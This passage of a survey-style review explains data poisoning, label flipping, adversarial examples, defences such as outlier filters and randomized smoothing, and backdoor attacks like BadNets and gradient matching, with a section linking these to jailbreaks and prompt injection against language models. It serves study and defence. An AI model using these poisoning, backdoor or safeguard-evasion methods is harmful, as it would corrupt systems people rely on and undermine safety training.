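Finding the worst possible attack is still difficult. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) studied an attacker who adds a fixed number of points with prescribed labels and chooses their features. They replaced the learner's training with its optimality condition and rewrote the problem so that the only difficult parts left were products of two unknowns. A solver can then compute an upper limit on the damage from any attack of this kind. On eight datasets, the new formulation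 gave much tighter limits in the same computing time, but it was still hard to prove that any attack was the worst possible. Costa and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Guedes-Ayala and others of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), in which only toy examples could be solved completely. A defence that survives the best known attack may therefore fail against a better one.

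### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can change only labels can't use gradients directly, because a label is either flipped or not. He has to choose which labels to flip, and the number of possible choices doubles with every record. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Xiao and Eckert formulated the search for the most harmful flips as an optimisation problem and gave an algorithm for attacking SVMs.

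In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip to change the prediction for one chosen case. After the flips, some linear classifier must fit every training label and put the chosen case in the class the attacker wants. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. To do so, they translated a standard hard problem, which is to pick the fewest nodes in a network that touch every link. Each node becomes a training example, and each link becomes an example that no suitable classifier can fit unless the attacker flips the label of a node at one of its ends.

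For larger datasets, they computed a range instead of an exact answer. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, found the minimum for each part and added these up. The true minimum cannot be smaller than this sum, because a classifier that fits the whole dataset also has to fit each part. Any linear classifier that makes the prediction the attacker wants gives an upper bound, since he could flip exactly the labels it contradicts.

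Gupta and colleagues applied this to 15 public datasets and found that the average number of flips could be as low as 3% of the training labels. Individual cases can need far fewer. In a dataset with thousands of handwritten digits, relabelling two examples of "0" as "4" made a classifier misclassify a certain test "0" as "4".

These counts don't predict the result of an actual training run, because the learner might choose another classifier that still labels the "0" correctly. The counts can also be too high, because when no linear classifier fits even the clean labels, they include examples that the learner would have misclassified anyway.

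### Filtering outliers, and a certificate

The usual defence is to discard suspicious records before training. In the straight-line example, limiting x and y meant the attacker needed 100 records instead of 1. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied two such filters for classifiers. The "sphere" filter removes points that are too far from the centre of their class. The "slab" filter draws a line through the centres of the two classes and removes points that are too far from their own centre along this line.

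Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a limit on the damage from every attack that passes the filter, including attacks that nobody has thought of. They argue as follows:

1. With enough data, the model's average loss on new cases is close to its average loss on the clean training points.
2. Losses are never negative, so the total loss on the clean points is at most the total loss on the clean and poisoned points together.
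3. The learner picks the model that minimises this combined loss, so any other fixed model θ has a combined loss at least as high.
4. For a fixed θ, the worst the attacker can do is to place all his points where the loss is highest among the points that the filter accepts.

If the poisoned points number ε times the clean ones, the trained model's loss is therefore at most about

(average loss of θ on the clean points) + ε · (highest loss of θ on any accepted point).

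This limit holds for every θ, so the defender looks for the θ that makes it smallest. Steinhardt and colleagues do this with an online learner. In each round, they find the accepted point that is worst for the current model and adjust the model to it. The points they collect form an actual attack. The combined loss that this attack causes differs from the certified limit by at most the online learner's average regret (here, its extra loss compared with the best single model), which shrinks as the number of rounds grows. They also assume the filter doesn't remove enough clean points to change the model much.

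For the straight line with x and y limited to 1 and ε = 0.03, the smallest value is 0.117. The best attack with three points lowers the slope only to 0.94, and the average loss on the clean points is 0.003. The certificate is far above that loss because the line doesn't fit the poisoned points, and their loss makes up nearly all of the 0.117. The certificate is close to the true damage only when the learner fits the poisoned points.

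Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which no real defender would know. On images of the digits 1 and 7, they certified an error of at most 7% even when the attacker added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, and no attack they tried raised the error above 4%.

The filter did much worse on a set of 25,000 IMDB reviews that a classifier had to sort into positive and negative. Adding 3% poisoned reviews, or 750, raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, and the two class centres are close together. An attacker can therefore write very harmful reviews that stay within the allowed distance.

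In practice, a defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may already be poisoned. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the digit classifier. At 30%, their attack raised the error from 1% to 40%, because the poisoned points shifted the estimated centre and turned the slab until it accepted points far outside the clean data. Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector had the same weakness, since each point it accepted moved its centre.

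Computing the certificate requires a clean dataset, so the certificate can be used to test a defence at the design stage but gives no guarantee for a model trained on data of unknown quality. Computing it also requires a convex loss, which rules out deep networks.

### Poison that passes the filter

In work that first circulated in 2018, Koh and others restricted the optimisation to points that the defence's filters would accept, and added no more than 3% poisoned data. One of their methods, which Costa and colleagues summarise, avoids most of the two-level problem. The attacker first picks a "decoy", a model that does badly on clean data, and then looks for points that pass the filters and make the decoy satisfy the learner's optimality condition.

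In the straight-line example, the decoy could be the line with slope 0. That slope is optimal when the sum of x·y over all points is zero. The clean points contribute 100, so the poisoned points have to contribute −100. Without a filter, the attacker can do this with one point at (10, −10). If the filter limits x and y to between −1 and 1, no accepted point can contribute less than −1, so the attacker needs at least 100 points, which can all be at (1, −1).

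*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) gives lower limits, for real classifiers, on the number of poisoned points any attack needs to produce a given model. The decoy method used far more points than this limit to produce its model for the digits 1 and 7, so either it uses more points than it needs or the true minimum is well above the limit.

Koh and others also showed that, in theory, the attacker can concentrate his poison at just two places if he can use fractional copies of a point. But tight clusters can reveal an attack. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) designed four filters against a quick method that skips the two-level problem and places wrongly labelled points unusually close together, near the centre of the opposite class. Two of the filters, including one that flags points too close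 to their neighbours, separated poisoned from clean points perfectly on two sets of images. But they built the filters around the features of this one attack, and an adaptive attacker could spread his points out.

Regression, where the learner predicts a number, gives an attacker even more freedom, because he can shift a value slightly instead of flipping a label. Earlier attacks on regression often pushed values to the edge of the allowed range, where a filter for extreme values can detect them. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that maximises damage while minimising the risk of detection. Each poisoned point then does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. The researchers argue that these may be easy to add. If a factory's sensors all come from one supplier, for example,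 he can compromise many of them through the same flaw.

These attacks got past the leading defences even though the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. TRIM, one of these defences, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points with the smallest errors, which does little against poison that causes only small errors. In some cases, the defended model performed worse than an undefended one. Most of the defences also require the share of poisoned data as an input, which a defender rarely knows. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a filter called BayesClean that doesn't need this figure. It uses the uncertainty of the model's prediction at each point to decide which points to filter out, and it improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and there were many poisoned points.

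Another option is to have experts check a few records. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that experts have verified a small number of training images, some as clean and some as poisoned. Their method compares every other image with these examples and discards those that resemble the poisoned ones. They tested it on deep networks, against an attacker who very slightly altered correctly labelled images to get one test image misclassified. In each test, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Finding the first few poisoned examples may be the hard part, though, since professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this kind in an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite.

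## Attacks on trained models and the search for defences, from 2013

Poisoning requires some access to the data a model learns from. An attacker without that access can still change the inputs to a trained model, as spammers did in the early 2000s by adding innocent words to their emails. From 2013, attacks of this kind on deep neural networks became the main subject of research on adversarial robustness. Most early defences failed, which led researchers to adopt stricter tests that apply equally to defences against poisoning.

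### Images that networks misread

Deep networks had recently become the best method for recognising objects in photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make such a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. For every image they tried, in every network they studied, they found a change that was barely visible. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". A leading network of the time classified all the photographs in one altered set as ostriches, although they looked unchanged to a person.

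Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong made a network misclassify every digit.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also cause errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues computed some against a network that recognised handwritten digits and tested them on a smaller one, which had made no errors on the original images. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the altered images, though stronger random noise caused no errors. An attacker who can't see inside a model can therefore train a similar one and compute adversarial examples against it, which may also work on the target.

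### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. One early guess had been the opposite, that the networks are extremely irregular functions, with small pockets of wrong answers near every right one.

Take a linear classifier with 1,000 features, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have an average size of 0.1, and some are negative. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.01, so he raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01. Each change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 on average, always in the same direction, and together they move it by 1. In general, the score moves by

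ε · m · n,

where ε is the change per feature, m the average size of a weight and n the number of features. In logistic regression, a shift of 1 can turn a probability of 38% into 62%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by only about 0.03.

The spammer in the study by Dalvi and colleagues also attacked a linear score, but each word he changed counted as effort, so he added a few words with strong scores. An attacker who is limited in how much he can change each pixel does better by changing every pixel slightly. As with Mei and Zhu's ice records, how the attacker's effort is measured determines what the attack looks like.

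For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss, which gives the "fast gradient sign" attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss responds to each pixel. The attacker keeps only its sign and moves each pixel by the full ε in that direction. This takes much less computation than finding a poisoned training point, because θ stays fixed and the attacker doesn't have to work out how retraining would change the model.

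On handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the range from white to black, the attack raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. People could still read the altered digits easily. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the altered digits wrong, so the problem isn't limited to deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues then added such images, correctly labelled, to the network's training data, and kept computing new ones as the network changed. This was an early form of adversarial training. The error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on randomly altered digits barely helped. When the network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

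The linear explanation is at best incomplete. Many networks are made of linear pieces, each covering a region of inputs. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the path to the adversarial image crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out strict linearity, though a network's response could still be roughly linear if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes.

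A more recent explanation is that a network accepts a huge range of images as, say, a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a cat. The images were small colour ones of 3,072 numbers each, and the "cats" found this way varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of one kind of object vary in only about 10 to 20. If the network's "cats" fill nearly the whole space of possible images, a photograph of a dog is bound to be close to one of them.

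CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions, had the same problem. The images it matched to a meaningless string of letters varied in as many directions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust of 18 networks had fewer such directions. This is only a correlation, and the 90% threshold may account for part of it. Robust networks usually assign only 60% to 70% confidence to real photographs they classify correctly, so 90% is a stricter requirement for them.

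### Training against the worst allowed change

The fast gradient sign attack takes one large step, but the gradient can change along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many small steps instead, a method called projected gradient descent:

next x = Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))).

The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step and moves each pixel by a small amount α. If a pixel goes beyond the limit, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, the limit is 8 and α is 2. A pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the gradient for that pixel stays positive, it reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. Other pixels may reverse direction as the image changes.

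Mądry and colleagues made this attack part of the training objective:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

From the inside out, the terms are:

- δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of changes he may make, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than 8.
- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the network's loss on the changed image. The label y stays the same because the picture still shows the same thing.
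- The maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so projected gradient descent supplies an approximation.
- The average runs over images and their labels, and training adjusts θ to make this average worst-case loss small.

In an attack on a trained model, the learner commits to θ first, and the attacker then responds to the finished model. Poisoning reverses this order, because the attacker chooses his points before the learner trains on them.

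For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst change reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With the 1,000 weights above, this reduction is 1 point, so adversarial training treats an example that the classifier gets right by 1.5 points as if the margin were only 0.5. Spreading weight over many features therefore helps only if they improve the prediction by more than the attacker can take away.

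Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. With ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. With adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by an attacker who could take 20 steps within the limit of 8.

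The result depends on how well projected gradient descent finds the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and always reached a similar loss. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though a rare, far worse change could still exist.

An example shows why accuracy on unaltered images can fall. Suppose a classifier has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 85% of the time. It also has 1,000 weak features, each of which leans towards the right class by 0.005 on average, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. Adding up the weak features gives the right class about 94% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.01 can make all the weak features lean towards the wrong class, and accuracy falls to about 6%. A classifier that uses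 only the strong feature is right 85% of the time with or without the attack. The proposed explanations of adversarial examples listed by Salvatore and colleagues include reliance on features that predict well but are easy to manipulate.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences appeared at the same time, often with better reported results than adversarial training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine of them, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The papers claimed, without a proof, that these defences could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the defences worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits on the attacker that each paper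 had set.

A defence that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 shows how this can happen. Raising a pixel from 101 to 102 changes nothing, because both round to 100. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and projected gradient descent, the standard attack, has no direction to follow. The network still has adversarial examples, since raising a pixel from 103 to 106 changes its rounded value from 100 to 110.

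To get the information back, the attacker runs the image through the whole system, including the rounding, but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. The rounded image is close to the original, so this gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough. Athalye and colleagues used this method against defences that made gradients useless or wrong. When a defence altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. When a defence passed the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem so that the attack could bypass those stages.

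The attacks broke six defences completely, cutting their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, on handwritten digits, kept 55%. The other two defences didn't hide gradients. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it kept 15% against changes half as large.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is hiding gradients:

- An attack with one step does better than one with many.
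- An attacker who can't see the model does better than one who can.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit, though he could then simply replace them with images of something else.

In all four cases the stronger attacker does worse, or fails at something that should be easy, so the attack must be at fault.

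Researchers had tested most of the seven broken defences, but against attacks that those defences happened to disable. They now judge a defence by adaptive attacks. Withstanding many attacks doesn't prove a defence secure, because a single successful attack is enough to refute it. The same standard applies to filters against poisoning, such as those of Gulciftci and Gursoy.

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, so researchers also use a test called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but corrects the figure if researchers find a better attack. Four published defences at the bottom of its CIFAR-10 table have at least 89% accuracy on unaltered images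 but less than 1.5% under attack.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robustness. A 2024 method called MeanSparse suppresses small variations inside a network that has already had adversarial training. Applied to the most robust network on the leaderboard, it appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that used the 2018 trick of replacing the troublesome step in the gradient reduced that figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust because the comparison uses only AutoAttack figures.

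### A vote among noisy copies

A certified defence avoids this contest by proving that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Until 2019, most such proofs worked only for fairly small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analysed a method that works with networks of any size and treats them as black boxes.

The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and takes the most common class as the answer. The noise is much larger than the changes the method protects against. A small adversarial change shifts all the noisy copies slightly, but it can't change many of their classifications.

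Suppose the top class would get a share p₁ of the votes if the defender could cast infinitely many, and the second class a share p₂. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the vote is 90% "dog" to 10% "cat", R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the vote is 99% to 1%, R is 1.16.

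For two classes, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d.
2. The defender knows only that the network classifies 90% of the original cloud as "dog". In the worst case, the other 10% all lie on the side towards which the cloud is moving, behind a flat boundary.
3. That boundary starts 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the move brings it d/σ standard deviations closer.
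4. "Dog" keeps its majority until the boundary reaches the centre, which happens at d = 1.28σ = 0.64.

No larger radius can follow from the vote shares alone, because a network with exactly this boundary would change its answer just beyond 0.64.

In practice the defender casts a limited number of votes and can only estimate the shares. If 1,000 noisy copies are all classified as "dog", the defender can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 99.3%. With σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of about 1.23. A larger radius would take more votes or more noise, but more noise also makes the images harder to classify.

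Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a much harder set of large photographs in 1,000 classes. For each radius, they chose the noise level that worked best:

| Radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

No later attack can lower the certified figures, but they cover only small changes. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change a single pixel value by half its range, or change all of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet image by only a third of one brightness level out of 255. RobustBench's ImageNet test allows every value to change by 4 levels, a distance of about 6.1.

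Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate for poisoned training sets bounds a model's average loss and does not apply to deep networks, whereas this certificate covers individual predictions by any kind of network.

### The CIFAR-10 record in 2026

The most widely reported measure of progress is accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard was still led by a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It classifies 73.71% of the test images correctly under the strongest known attack.

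| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from zero to 44%, and later work added almost 30 points while also recovering most of the accuracy lost on unaltered images. The gains have also lasted. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% for their method in 2017, and stronger attacks since then have lowered that figure by less than two points.

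The recent gains came largely from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on 300 million images generated by other models, whereas CIFAR-10 has only tens of thousands. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because computing an attack on each image makes every training step take about nine times as much computation. They fitted curves to the results of many smaller runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however much computing power was used. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

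To estimate human performance, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong, and they misclassified many of them too. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would have got all the other images right. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Without these images, the network's accuracy is 79.49% and the people's is 96.46%.

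A perfect score on the benchmark is therefore neither possible nor desirable, and the gap between networks and people is smaller than it appears from the raw figure. But the human figure comes from three researchers looking at images designed to fool a network rather than to fool them.

How much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered images depends on which ordinary networks they are compared with. The leading robust network is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary network on RobustBench. Bunzel compared robust networks with the best ordinary ones anywhere, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust networks trail that figure by 5.9 points on average. The gap is 13.1 points on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Some of this gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best ordinary networks often use better designs. Across all 98 robust CIFAR-10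 networks, the average gap to the best ordinary one was 12.0 points. Bunzel matched 96 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the average gap for those was 7.6 points.

Progress on one benchmark has also carried over poorly to others. On CIFAR-100, the leading network on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly, but only 42.66% under attack. Athalye and colleagues had already noted that training against one measure of change gives limited protection under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) applies several measures to ten networks from the leaderboard and argues that testing with only one can hide a network's worst failures.

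Research on the benchmark continues. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that using the internal features of image-generating models during training improves results both with and without an attack. But Bunzel's July 2026 comparison of 98 CIFAR-10 networks includes none from after 2024. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, after more than a decade of work, networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

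### From altered pixels to manipulated prompts

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are evasion attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email.

The methods developed for images don't transfer easily to chatbots, because the training objective of Mądry and colleagues requires a precise set S of allowed changes. For an image, S can be all changes that move no pixel's value by more than 8, and the correct label stays the same for all of them. A person writing to a chatbot can write anything, with no original prompt to stay close to. There may also be no single right answer, so someone has to decide which responses count as failures. Salvatore and colleagues argue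 that making a model behave well over all possible texts and images may be even harder than the unsolved problem of adversarial examples.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Athalye and colleagues had found the same for image classifier defences in 2018. The title describes the order of moves in adversarial training, where the attacker responds to a model that the defender has already fixed. A low success rate for attacks written before a defence existed is therefore weak evidence that the defence is secure.

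Results on CIFAR-10 show that defenders can make lasting progress when they define the threat precisely and test against adaptive attacks. These results offer little reassurance about language models, whose attackers don't stay within any such definition. The evaluation method is the main thing that has carried over to language models.

Image attacks still matter for these systems because many language models now accept pictures and sound as well as text. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which a slightly altered image got a model to ignore its safety training, even though the accompanying text was harmless. Each additional type of input gives attackers something else to manipulate, and some attacks work only by combining inputs that look innocent separately. A defender who checks only the text, or checks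 each input separately, can miss these attacks.

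## Backdoors and targeted poisoning of deep networks, from 2017

Most of the poisoning attacks described so far made a model worse overall. Such damage is easy to notice, because developers normally test a model on examples held back from training before they use it. From 2017, researchers turned to attacks that leave overall accuracy alone and change one behaviour, such as the answer to one particular input or to any input with a trigger. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that deep networks suit these attacks because the networks are large enough to memorise a few odd examples without doing noticeably worse on the rest. Kearns and Li's limit on false examples offers little guidance here, since a single misread image hardly affects a model's overall error.

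### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays a company to train a network. The customer tests the network on his own images and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. The company is the attacker and can do whatever it likes during training. It copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the wrong label and trains the network on both the original images and the altered copies.

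With handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern in a corner that is otherwise always dark. In one version, the attacker wanted every marked digit read as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network, so the customer's test would not have revealed the backdoor. On marked digits, the backdoored network gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set.

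Gu and colleagues then attacked a network that recognises US traffic signs. The triggers were stickers the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by the network without a backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

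The backdoor partly survived further training. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as someone who downloaded it might do. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. When the original network had no backdoor, the trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

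Retraining every layer is much more likely to erase a backdoor, but Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, designed an attack that survives such retraining. The attacker plants the backdoor in a general-purpose image network, then trains the network to suppress it so that it is dormant on release. The backdoor reappears when a user trains the whole network further on clean images, with success rates of up to 97%. Of the seven defences the researchers tried, six didn't reliably remove the backdoor without badly damaging the network, and the seventh works only on CLIP models. The attacker must guess the user's task well enough to collect similar images.

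In both studies the attacker trains the network himself, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings to make an attack work. Their 10% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would need if he could only contribute data. Khan and Abusaqer attacked classifiers through the data alone, and those classifiers learned a similar trigger at 5%.

### Poison with the right label

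Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made poisoned images whose labels look correct to a careful person, unlike a stop sign labelled "speed limit", which looks wrong to anyone who checks the data. Their attack needs no trigger, so the attacker does not have to alter the input he wants misclassified. He could put a poisoned image on the web and wait for a data-collection program to pick it up.

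Suppose he wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The network converts an image x into a list of features f(x), and its last layer assigns a class to those features. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog and alters it to minimise

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the fish photograph and b the original dog photograph. The first term pulls the features of the altered image towards those of the fish. The second keeps the image looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two. A person still sees a dog and labels it "dog". To fit that label, the network has to shift the boundary between the two classes, and the fish photograph, which has almost the same features, ends up on the dog side as well.

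Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a network with fixed feature layers, training only the last layer on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They made 1,099 attempts, each with a different target and a single poisoned image, and all succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. This case was unusually easy because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit any poisoned image exactly. Shafahi and colleagues note that 100% success isn't generally possible.

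A single poisoned image failed when the researchers trained all the layers. The network adjusted its earlier layers until the poisoned image again had the features of its labelled class, while the target's features stayed the same. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each poisoned image, at up to 30% opacity, and used many different images. With 50 of them, or about 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the network classified a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. The network still started from weights already trained on clean images.

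### Matching the gradient

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked networks trained from random weights. Such a network learns by taking many small steps against the gradient of its training loss. The attacker wants these steps to also lower the loss on a target image with the wrong label. The attacker can't add the mislabelled target to the training set, so he alters correctly labelled images until their gradient points in the same direction as the target's.

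Take a network with just two parameters, and suppose the gradient for the mislabelled target is (3, 4). If the poisoned images have the gradient (6, 8), a training step of size 0.01 against it lowers the target's loss by about

0.01 × (3 × 6 + 4 × 8) = 0.5.

If their gradient is (8, −6) instead, the two products cancel out and the step does nothing for the attacker. The angle between the gradients decides whether the attack makes progress, so the attacker alters his images to minimise

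1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖),

where g is the gradient for the mislabelled target and h the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images. The expression is 0 when they point in exactly the same direction.

The attacker computes all this on one trained network of his own and doesn't have to simulate the victim's training, which avoids most of the two-level problem. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet with an earlier method, which simulated parts of the training, would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their method took less than four hours. It relies on the gradients staying aligned while the victim's network changes, and in their measurements the gradients stayed roughly aligned.

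In an attack on ImageNet, researchers altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. In 80% of runs, the trained network put the target image in the class the attacker had chosen. The researchers also tried Google's commercial training service, which doesn't reveal the design of its networks. With 0.1% of the images altered by up to 32 levels, the attacker's class was the network's top prediction in one run out of five and among its top five predictions in every run.

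Filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing, because the features of the poisoned images were spread out like those of clean ones. Han and colleagues' method finds most poison of this kind, but only if experts have already identified a few examples. Geiping and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example. Getting the attack's success rate below 15% this way lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

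### What the success rates hide

Success rates like these depend heavily on the test conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild and others, 2021) therefore introduced a benchmark for comparing attacks under the same conditions. In the part that Geiping and colleagues reproduce, the attacker can alter 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 8 levels, and the network starts from random weights. Four earlier attacks succeeded in at most 4% of trials on any of three network designs. The method of Shafahi and colleagues never exceeded 3%, compared with about 60% in their own experiment, where the network started from pretrained weights and the poisoned images contained a copy of the target.

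Gradient matching did much better but was also sensitive to the conditions. Poison computed on one network design succeeded in 45% of trials on that design and in only 8% on another. Computing it on six networks of three designs brought the average to 41%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) agrees that test conditions matter greatly but notes that the attacks still succeed in many of them and may get stronger.

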